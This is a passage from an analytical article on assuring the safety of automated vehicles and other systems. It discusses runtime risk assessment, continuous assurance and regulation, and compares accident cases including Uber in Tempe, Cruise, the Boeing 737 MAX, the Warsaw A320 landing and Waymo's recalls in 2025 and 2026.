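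Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, cites this loss of speed as a reason to move away from worst-case assumptions. One of its methods is SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment), which Reich and Trapp introduced in 2020. The software classifies the situation, uses a Bayesian network to predict what other people intend, generates the paths they may take, and calculates the risk. It can use clues that appear before anyone moves towards the car.

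Suppose, for illustration, that a child runs out from behind 1 parked van in 100 million, and that the managing system tolerates a chance of up to 1 in 10 million. The car can pass at 50 km/h. Then a ball rolls into the road. If a ball comes before half of such children, and otherwise appears at 1 van in a million, the probability of a child is now

(0.5 × 10⁻⁸) / (0.5 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. The managing system slows the car before any sensor has detected the child.

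*LADRI* (2024) estimates risk with machine learning instead of the Bayesian network. *ReSonAte* (2021) estimates it by combining hazard diagrams from the design stage with the current surroundings and the likelihood of component failures. Its developers tried it in simulations of a car and an underwater vehicle.

Reich and Trapp wanted to balance risk against driving performance, particularly outside the worst case. SINADRA helps a car drive less cautiously in situations that its designers have modelled, and someone had to add the ball to its network. This is useful, but it is not the same as coping with unforeseen situations. Schneider and colleagues list two unsolved problems: identifying the relevant risk factors, and combining them into a boundary between safe and unsafe situations.

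### If designers knew when to adapt

Burton and McDermid raise a version of this problem with their own proposal. If designers can state the conditions in which the car should adapt, they could have built the response into the main system. The planner could slow the car for a ball without any managing system. This would make the car robust against a situation its designers understood, but no better prepared for situations they didn't understand.

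They reply that the managing system must use a fundamentally different model, so that it can observe and infer things that the managed system cannot. A condition that is unforeseen in one model can then still be covered by the other.

Trapp's essay gives the example of an object detector that fails to recognise a camel because its training images included none. A managing system can stop the car without the concept of a camel. It needs only to detect a solid body in the way and apply the rule that a car cannot drive through one. The same rule would protect the person kneeling to change a tyre, even if the braking car's network did not classify them as a pedestrian and nobody had foreseen the situation.

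A single general concept partly solves this problem, because it can cover countless cases that designers never thought of individually and is simpler to check than a list of them. But designers still have to choose the concept in advance, and they can choose one that is too narrow or too broad. A car that checks only for solid bodies standing on the road would miss fresh concrete, in which automated cars have got stuck. If the concept is so broad that the car brakes hard for an empty cardboard box on a motorway, it endangers the people behind.

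A supporter of ISO 21448 could fairly call the solid-body rule a good design-time safeguard. In that case, what Burton and McDermid call resilience is robustness with a second, more general model. They partly accept this when they describe resilience "from the perspective of the control system". The distinction is still useful in practice, because two models with different gaps cover more conditions than one, but it does not show that any machine can cope with conditions outside both.

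Burton and McDermid consider two further reasons for keeping the systems separate. The systems can back each other up because they work differently, and designers can optimise one for usefulness and the other for safety. Burton and McDermid think these reasons may hold for simple failures, but that for systemic failures it will be hard to escape "the trap of the semantic gap". People who cannot fully specify how a car should behave will also struggle to specify when its behaviour has become dangerous.

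One suggestion is that machine learning might produce a different model for the monitor. This would help only if the learned monitor used different information from the main network. A monitor trained on the same recorded drives may have the same gaps.

Fraunhofer's essay concedes that run-time adaptation reaches its limit at unknown unknowns. Trapp does not expect machines to learn new concepts on their own in the foreseeable future. In a situation it cannot interpret, the system should react safely, if necessary with an emergency stop, and report to its engineers, who can then extend its models. The emergency stop is a weak point in this plan because stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is itself dangerous. Even when the car cannot interpret a situation, it must understand enough of it to choose a safe reaction. It must also detect that it cannot interpret the situation, which is a separate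 problem.

### People as supervisors

A human driver is the most obvious source of knowledge that the software lacks. Burton and McDermid accept human supervision as another way to achieve resilience, but they warn that the driver and the managing system may work against each other. For example, if the managing system changed how the brakes respond to steering on the bend, the driver could misunderstand that change too. They recommend limiting self-adaptation where a driver can supervise closely and allowing more where nobody can.

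An override is useful only if the person using it understands the system's limits and the consequences of acting, has time to think, and has information from a source other than the system. The person must also be able to carry out an action that automation has made rare, so companies or regulators may need to require rehearsals.

Time is often the hardest of these to provide. In level 3 automation, drivers may look away from the road but must take over when prompted. Schneider and colleagues note that many people doubt this works in practice, because today's sensors may not reach far enough ahead to give the driver time to regain awareness of the traffic. They consider it cleaner to take the driver out of the task. That avoids confusion over who is in charge, but the car then has no driver who might recognise the fresh concrete.

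### When to reopen an assurance case

An assurance case depends on assumptions about the roads, the people and the machine, and these can become false after release. Burton and McDermid therefore recommend continuous assurance, in which engineers keep collecting evidence and re-evaluating the argument. While a managing system is meant to keep the car safe during each trip, in continuous assurance engineers look for flaws in the original reasons for trusting the car.

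Four kinds of observation might reopen the case for the braking car:

- *The surroundings.* Engineers assumed that glare occurs in 1% of driving hours, but the fleet records it in 3%, which triples the hourly risk from this condition.
- *People's dealings with the system.* Drivers begin to override the braking more often, which may mean that conditions have changed.
- *The system itself.* The network receives more images unlike those in its training data, or the managing system has to intervene more often.
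- *The assurance case.* A claim no longer has valid support. Engineers can detect this only if they have stated the limits within which each claim holds. They might have written, for example, that the claim about glare needs review once glare exceeds 1.5% of hours.

A related precaution is to compare the conditions engineers designed the car for with those in which a company uses it. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) proposes that companies define a "target operating domain" for this purpose that includes the specific location. A car whose design domain is "city streets in daylight" may work well in one city and badly in another where the main roads point into the winter sun.

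Engineers also have to tell a real change from a passing fluctuation, which Burton and McDermid pose as an open question. Ordinary statistics can help in some cases. If the managing systems in a fleet normally intervene ten times a week, a week with 14 interventions is weak evidence of a real change, because chance alone would produce at least that many about one week in seven. Chance would be very unlikely to produce ten such weeks in a row, but a serious fault in the argument may have hurt someone during those ten weeks.

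After finding a flaw, engineers can run more tests, change the car, restrict where it operates, or do maintenance checks more often. If they change the car, they must also review the assurance case again. In January 2023, Burton and McDermid knew of no public data on this kind of monitoring in the car industry. Their example came from healthcare, where a researcher used Bayesian networks to compare the actual causes of medication errors with those in the hazard analysis.

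### Three layers of monitoring

Burton and McDermid apply the same cycle of observation and adaptation at three layers. For the braking car, they might work as follows:

| Layer | Who or what acts | Observation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and human factors | The car and its driver | The camera image has lost contrast | The car slows down |
| Management and operations | The manufacturer or fleet operator | Glare is three times as common as engineers assumed | Engineers retest the car and restrict its use |
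| Regulation and governance | The regulator | Cars of every make miss people who are kneeling | The regulator changes the approval tests |

The upper two layers draw on more driving than any single car, but they react slowly. Burton and McDermid object that field monitoring under ISO 21448 requires some car to meet each unknown condition first, and the same objection applies to these layers. Only the technical layer can help that first car. The other layers can prevent a first accident only if they find leading indicators, which are signs that risk is growing before anyone is hurt. Burton and McDermid suggest counts of human interventions, software updates and changes to assurance cases as indicators for regulators. They admit that leading indicators are hard to define and that engineers may recognise many of them only afterwards.

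The counts are also ambiguous. Frequent software updates might mean that a manufacturer is finding many dangerous flaws, or that it is more diligent than its competitors. A regulator that penalised updates would encourage companies to leave flaws unfixed.

### What a regulator can do without a standard

Standards take years to agree, so regulators often have to decide on a system before a suitable one exists. Burton and McDermid describe three choices:

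1. *Apply existing standards.* The regulator restricts the function or its surroundings until the old standards fit. It might approve automated lane keeping only on well-mapped roads in good weather.
2. *Accept equivalent measures.* The regulator sets out what the system must achieve, and the manufacturer has to argue that the car is as safe as the existing standards would require. Some uncertainty remains, which the regulator has to offset with conditions on use and with monitoring.
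3. *Prohibit the system.* If nobody can make that argument, the system stays off the road.

To help with the decision, they propose assessing a task's complexity, meaning how hard it is to model everything relevant to it. Recognising speed-limit signs is simpler in this sense than recognising pedestrians in a city. There is no agreed scale for complexity, and they expect regulators will only be able to compare new tasks with familiar ones.

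The second choice depends heavily on what happens after approval. In 2022 the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation proposed that manufacturers submit a safety case before deployment and that an in-use regulator then monitor the cars. The regulator could specify which events companies had to report. If one make had too many accidents, the regulator would work with its manufacturer. If every make had the same problem, the regulator would suspect the technical rules and revise them.

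Actual requirements in January 2023 were less complete. In August 2022, the European Union had adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles. These combined a fixed set of test scenarios with an assessment of the safety concept, and required in-service reporting as a condition of approval. A United Nations regulation set high-level safety requirements for automated lane keeping, and a UN working party was still preparing more general requirements. Burton and McDermid knew of no standard, existing or in development, that dealt adequately with resilience.

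The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has collected crash reports under a Standing General Order. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the reports from July 2021 to November 2023 covered more than 2,400 crashes of vehicles with driver assistance and nearly 340 of vehicles with fully automated driving. These counts do not show which kind of vehicle is safer, because they leave out how far each kind drove. They are also lagging indicators, since they include only crashes that have already happened.

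### Causal models and arguments against oneself

Since 2023, researchers have proposed better models for the managing system and better ways of finding weaknesses in the assurance case. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (2026), Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti of the University of York, McDermid's university, propose a causal model of the conditions in which a system can operate safely. The model covers the system's surroundings and internal state in a form that people can read and software can check. Engineers would use it for hazard analysis before release and for monitoring afterwards.

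This could narrow the semantic gap, because the assumptions behind a safety requirement would be explicit and the car could check them as it drove. For instance, if the requirement assumes that glare affects safety only through the camera, monitoring might reveal that glare also makes pedestrians misjudge the car's distance. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with driving examples. However, deriving both the car's requirements and its monitor from one causal model works against the reply that the managing system should be fundamentally different, because anything missing from the model is missing from both.

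Assurance 2.0, a framework for assurance cases, requires engineers to look for reasons their own argument might be wrong and record each one as a "defeater". For example, a defeater for the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians might be that the test images included nobody who was kneeling. The engineers would then have to answer it with evidence, narrow the claim, or openly accept it as a residual doubt.

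*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0* (Chen, 2025) finds that Assurance 2.0 still has problems with measuring confidence, managing residual doubts and countering confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The paper's remedy is a checklist, adapted from a factory quality control scheme, that breaks claims down systematically. The paper applies it to an end-to-end driving system. Writing down defeaters, or objections to a claim, should expose some careless assumptions, but people can list only the objections that occur to them.

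### Recent work on resilience

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025) reviews nearly two decades of work on resilience and fault tolerance in cyber-physical systems. It classifies each disturbance by one of three origins, one of six system layers where it appears, and one of three effects, giving 54 possible combinations. Engineers can use this classification to see which disturbances a safeguard covers. For example, a filter for false sensor readings may do nothing about readings that are correct but late.

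One of the three origins is a mismatch between the software's model and the physical machine. For example, a drone that picks up a heavier load responds differently to its motors. If the control software keeps its old settings, the drone may become unstable even though every component works. Bulusu writes that such mismatches often account for a large share of failures in the field and that testing before deployment frequently misses them.

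The review identifies four persistent gaps:

- protection against manipulation of the physical behaviour that a controller's model describes
- guarantees of stability for controllers that use machine learning
- consistency between formal models and the software that actually runs
- records good enough for investigators to reconstruct a failure

The last gap matters for continuous assurance because engineers cannot correct an assurance case after an accident if the machine did not record what went wrong. Bulusu's idea of resilience is also broader than Burton and McDermid's. It includes safe behaviour under random disturbances and deliberate attacks, many of which designers can foresee, so a system could fill much of the grid and still be unprepared for conditions its designers did not foresee.

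The experiment in *RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It uses a managing system for a simulated robot that drives around and picks up a bottle while attackers interfere with its wheels, arms and grippers. At each step, the software checks whether a device that the task requires is compromised, whether overall performance has fallen too low, and whether an available repair would fix both problems. The robot counts as resilient if neither problem is present or if a repair would fix both. Otherwise it halts.

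The software calculates performance from the number of compromised devices:

score = e^−(a × required devices + b × other devices),

where *a* and *b* are penalties that the researchers choose. With both arms stopped and *b* = 0.2, for example, the score is e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67. Five of the eight scenarios show how this works:

| Attack | Repair available | Score after the attack | Minimum score | Result |
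|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms stopped, *b* = 0.04 | No | 0.93 | 0.72 | Task finished |
| Both arms stopped, *b* = 0.2 | No | 0.67 | 0.72 | Halted |
| Both arms stopped, *b* = 0.2 | Yes | 0.67, then 0.81 after repair of one arm | 0.72 | Task finished |
| Left wheels and left arm slowed | No | 0.7 | 0.8 | Halted |
| Left wheels and left arm slowed | Yes, for the wheels | 0.7, then above the minimum | 0.8, then 0.72 | Task finished 1.8 seconds late |

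The software behaved largely as its definitions require, which is what Imrell and colleagues set out to test. (The article has some inconsistencies. Its text and its summary table disagree on whether the robot finished in one of the other scenarios, and its parameter table gives *b* as 0.2 in the first row above, which does not fit the reported score.)

The first two rows also reveal a weakness in how performance was scored. The robot was driving to a destination, so it did not need its arms. The same attack was harmless in one run and stopped the robot in the other only because the researchers had chosen a larger penalty for that run. The score reflected their assumptions about performance, and the software did not measure how well the robot was driving. Imrell and colleagues acknowledge that finding realistic values is a task for future work.

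The software offers some protection against unforeseen attacks because it responds to a device being compromised, whatever the method of attack, much as in Powell's arbitrary failure model. A new kind of attack on the wheels would therefore produce the same response as a known one. But this works only if the robot detects the attack, and the researchers assumed perfect detection. They also specified in advance which devices the robot could repair, and every repair succeeded completely.

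### Specifying and testing for the unforeseen

Engineers cannot write a test for an unforeseen condition, because they have to foresee a condition to test for it. Passing a test shows only that a car is robust against the condition tested. A requirement to "withstand unforeseen events" is no easier to use, because nobody can say when a design has met it. A manufacturer might therefore add a managing system and call the car resilient without being any more able to justify its safety.

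Supporters of resilience reply that engineers can specify the response instead of the condition, for instance by requiring the car to slow down whenever its sensors disagree, whatever the reason. Engineers can test this by making the sensors disagree in many ways. With planned adaptation, they can also verify each configuration the car might switch to, even if they cannot predict every event that would make it switch. These methods are sound, but they verify only how a safeguard behaves once it is activated. A condition that causes the same error in all the sensors would not activate the slowdown, because the sensors would still agree.

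Schneider and colleagues would rely mainly on a last line of defence that is simple enough to assure by traditional methods. More sophisticated monitors, possibly with learned components, would surround it and ideally make it unnecessary. Engineers would then not have to prove the sophisticated parts correct. But the simple part must still work in the open world, and it may become more complex as designers enable it to distinguish a person from a cardboard box.

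Another approach is to have one team build the managing system without knowing the test conditions, while a second team looks for situations that defeat it. Because the designers did not foresee these tests, the share the car survives gives some indication of how well its general concepts work on new cases. This is better evidence than results from tests the designers wrote themselves. The second team may still overlook the same things as the first, because it draws on much the same human experience.

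Proponents acknowledge that much remains unsolved. Adler (2020), in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, wrote that it was still unclear how to assure that a system would always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks. Adler, who works at Fraunhofer IESE, was introducing a talk on possible solutions, including SINADRA. Burton and McDermid add that a complex system may change state too quickly for a monitor to detect the change and respond.

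## What accidents show about causes outside the fault model

Burton and McDermid's argument rests on a factual claim, that complex systems cause serious harm in ways no list of component failures contains. Accident investigations offer a way to test it, because they reconstruct what each part was doing. The same four questions apply to every case:

1. Did a component fail?
2. If so, was that failure in the fault model?
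3. Did the designers know about the condition that triggered the accident?
4. Did people or organisations carry part of the cause?

An accident without a component failure is only weak evidence for the limits of fault models if the designers already knew about the triggering condition. They could have prevented the accident by adding that condition to the fault model.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

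On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h while an operator in the driver's seat supervised. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

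The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and predicted its movement from the usual goal of that type of object and from its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

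| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
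| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

A few successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk and had to track them consistently to predict that they would cross.

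Uber had limited the system's deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to begin braking about 2.1 seconds before it reached the pedestrian. Only 0.4 seconds before that point, the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

The software determined that the pedestrian was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required braking at more than 8 m/s². In such an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking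 limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

Uber's system could disengage and alert the operator immediately after a sensor error or even a data-recording problem, but it had no comparable response to an object whose label kept changing.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16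 km/h in the other three. When Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

That left the operator, who spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

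The triggering condition was ordinary. Uber's test cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, its operators had seen people cross between junctions, and their training covered jaywalkers. Yet, in the NTSB's words, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it is compatible with the radar detection 5.6 seconds before impact.

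### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, then pulled forward and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent concluded the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The taxi had slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting the pedestrian.

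The dragging is more relevant to the fault model. After the impact, the software that detected objects in the lidar data no longer detected the woman. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that the taxi misjudged her location, its own location, and which part of the car had hit her. It classified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

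Pulling over after a scrape with another car makes sense because it gets the taxi out of traffic. Cruise's engineers had planned this as a safe reaction, but the software applied it in a situation where it was dangerous. An emergency stop can be dangerous too, so neither reaction is a safe default when the software has misidentified what happened.

On 7 November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In its description of the defect, which NHTSA quotes, Cruise gives the example of a taxi that has hit someone close to the ground in front of it.

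Nothing had broken, although one could say the collision detector failed because it gave the wrong answer. Under ISO 21448, that wrong answer would be an output insufficiency. The designers had clearly foreseen collisions, since the software had a response to them, but they had apparently not provided for a person too low for the lidar software to detect.

The evidence is less independent than the evidence from Tempe. Koopman (2024) analyses the crash using a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted 86-page technical report by Exponent. Cruise commissioned both. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors.

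The company's conduct after the crash did not cause the dragging, but it was also a problem, because a regulator cannot correct a hazard it has not heard about. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise acknowledged this in its statement. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives.

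### The Boeing 737 MAX and the landing at Warsaw

Each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes began with false data from a single sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, which changed how it handled in rare flight conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

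On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. When the pilots raised it again, MCAS pushed it back down, and this repeated until they lost control. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight. That flight's crew made an incomplete defect entry, and the fault was still there the next morning.

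A fault tree for MCAS would show the sensor as a single point of failure, and Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly. They judged one sensor acceptable because they expected pilots to recognise the movement and counter it within seconds. Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about flight safety, explains that Boeing assumed crews would treat a malfunction like any other pitch trim problem. The sensor fault also set off other alerts, which competed for the crew's attention. AVweb's *Lion Air* adds that Boeing had given pilots inadequate documentation, and that maintenance had not detected the miscalibrated sensor.

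The fault was therefore in the model, but the model underestimated its effect. Three crews are known to have faced MCAS with a false reading, including the one on Lion Air's previous flight, and two of them crashed. Suppose, for illustration, that designers expect pilots to lose control in only 1 of every 1,000 such events. If the true share were two in three, the estimated risk of a crash would be too low by a factor of almost 700, however accurate the failure rate for the sensor. (Three flights are far too few to establish the true share.)

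Boeing's later redesign made MCAS compare both sensors and stay inactive if they disagree, a conventional form of redundancy that fault analysis recommends. It also limited MCAS to one activation per event.

The landing accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 is a simpler example of software that followed its specification. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched down on a wet runway with one wing low, because its crew expected a crosswind. To prevent the spoilers and reverse thrust from deploying in flight, the software required weight on both main landing gears or, for the spoilers, fast-spinning wheels. The second gear came down firmly about nine seconds after the first, and the wheels did not spin fast enough on the wet surface. The aircraft slowed too late, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people.

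The restriction was meant to keep thrust reversers from deploying in flight, as one had on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 two years earlier, killing all 223 people aboard. But the specification defined "on the ground" by two measurements, and at Warsaw these did not match what the crew and designers meant by the phrase. This is a clear case of the semantic gap. The crew also contributed to the accident by landing fast and far along the runway with a tailwind.

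### Driverless-taxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

The driverless taxis now on American roads are much more capable than Uber's test car, but they still have some of the same difficulties. Waymo filed five recalls with federal regulators between December 2025 and November 2026. In such recalls, the company usually updates its software or restricts where the cars may drive.

#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by Waymo on 10 December, explains why some of the company's taxis stopped but then drove on too early. The cars had a feature to keep them from delaying buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what others will do. After the update, a car waiting behind a school bus might calculate that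 it was in the way and move.

Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations, but there had been no collisions. On this account, ISO's cycle of discovery and correction had worked fairly well.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and received no citations since March. NHTSA has yet to establish whether the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones. In one of the later incidents, in January, the car drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to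 *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child*, an account on the news aggregator Head Topics.

#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The car's sensing worked, and the weakness was in its programmed response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles.

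Waymo restricted its design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its taxis away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

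#### Roadworks and police signals

In April and May 2026, Waymo taxis entered closed construction zones on American freeways 13 times. Six cases were in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the entries to software that either failed to recognise the zone or gave higher priority to avoiding some other hazard. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, all of them had received an update that improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down if they might be in one.

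In early November, three Waymo taxis entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. A day later, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

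Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, affecting 4,488 driverless vehicles according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still developing the remedy when The Straits Times reported the filings in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The taxi had obeyed the officer, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

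This last case resembles the earlier ones in Tempe and San Francisco. Uber's software discarded the woman's past positions when her label changed, and Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian who had fallen below the view of its lidar software. Waymo's taxi seems to have stopped acting on the officer's signal once the officer was hidden. A human driver would normally remember someone they had just seen. Engineers could add "object disappears from view" to a list of triggering conditions, but that one entry would cover many different situations.

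#### Cautious cars that block the road

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo taxis stalled at the junctions. Head Topics reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand, and that the blockage held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Stopping at a dark traffic light may be safe for a single car that cannot determine how to proceed, but dozens of cars stopping for the same reason create a new hazard. Similarly, a single power fault can disable several sensors that designers had treated as independent.

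### The answers side by side

The table gives a short answer to each of the four questions. For cases without a failed component, the second question does not arise.

| Case | Did a component fail? | Was the failure in the fault model? | Was the triggering condition known? | Did people or organisations contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | No failure reported | – | Yes, people crossing away from crosswalks | Yes: distracted operator, poor safety management |
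| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Nothing broke, but the software misclassified the impact | – | Partly: collisions were, a person below the lidar view apparently was not | Yes: driver of the other car |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Yes, a sensor gave false readings | Yes, with its effect underestimated | Yes | Yes: assumption about pilots, documentation, maintenance |
| Airbus A320, Warsaw, 1993 | No | – | Partly: wet runways and uneven touchdowns were, but their combined effect was missed | Yes: fast landing with a tailwind |
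| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | No failure reported | – | Yes, but not the effect of the update | Yes: testing of the update missed it |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | No, the car detected the water | – | Yes | Yes: design domain included roads likely to flood |
| Waymo, roadworks, 2026 | No failure reported | – | Yes | Yes: the first remedy did not prevent further entries |

Six of the seven cases involved no broken component, so serious harm can arise without one. All seven depended on conditions that someone could have imagined. In most cases the designers knew about the condition, such as a pedestrian, water or roadworks, but had not worked out what their software would do in the particular circumstances.

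### Which accidents reach the record

Most of these seven cases are included because they are well documented and show a machine misjudging its surroundings. They are therefore not a random sample, and the count of six out of seven can't be used to estimate how common such accidents are.

Even a complete list of accidents would understate what fault analysis achieves, because it would omit the accidents that the analysis prevented. Suppose that without fault analysis, a type of car would have had 1,000 crashes from broken parts and 20 from functional insufficiencies. If the analysis prevents 99% of the crashes from broken parts and none of the others, investigators will see 10 of those crashes and all 20 of the others. Two-thirds of the recorded crashes then have causes outside the fault model, even though the analysis prevented 990. An engineer deciding what to improve next should look at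 the remaining 30, but they are not evidence that fault analysis achieved little.

Recalls are also biased towards fleet-wide software problems. None of the filings for Waymo's five recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 lists a broken part as the cause. But Waymo wrote those filings, and a taxi with a dead camera will probably stop and go to a workshop without anyone filing a recall. Software problems tend to lead to recalls because every copy of the software has them. In each of the three filings described above, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect.

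Older counts of incidents are even less informative about causes. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test vehicles in autonomous mode, not including the death in Tempe. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. One of the remaining two involved a bent bollard that stuck out into the lane. In the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The list shows who hit whom, but not why other drivers so often ran into the back of Uber's cars. Part of the reason could be hesitant or unexpected braking by the test cars, which would be a functional insufficiency that the count does not show.

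After a crash, investigators can trace a single condition back to the design and find that somebody had mentioned it, but before the crash it may have been one of thousands of entries, most of them harmless. "Known" in the table therefore means only that people had named the condition. Designers might still have had no good reason to prioritize it. Tempe is an exception, because jaywalkers were common enough for Uber to train its operators to expect them.

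### What the cases mean for the four views

The two 737 MAX crashes are an argument for component fault models. They killed 346 people, far more than all the other accidents in the table combined, and a second sensor, checked against the first, would probably have prevented both. The method had identified the right fault, but Boeing estimated its consequences poorly. However, an analysis limited to broken parts would have found nothing to correct in Tempe, and for the 737 MAX it also needed a realistic account of how pilots behave when several alarms go off at once.

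The cases fit ISO 21448's approach best. Jaywalkers, flood water, roadworks and school buses would be on any reasonable list of driving conditions, and designers could have tested for all of them. The difficulty is in finding a reliable remedy for a known condition. The August 2025 update made Waymo's taxis mishandle a situation they had previously handled, which means that a scenario can move back from area 1 (known and not hazardous) to a hazardous area. The taxis that entered roadworks in November did so after a recall for the same problem. These repeated incidents are evidence against treating each discovery as a permanent reduction in risk, though they do not refute the method.

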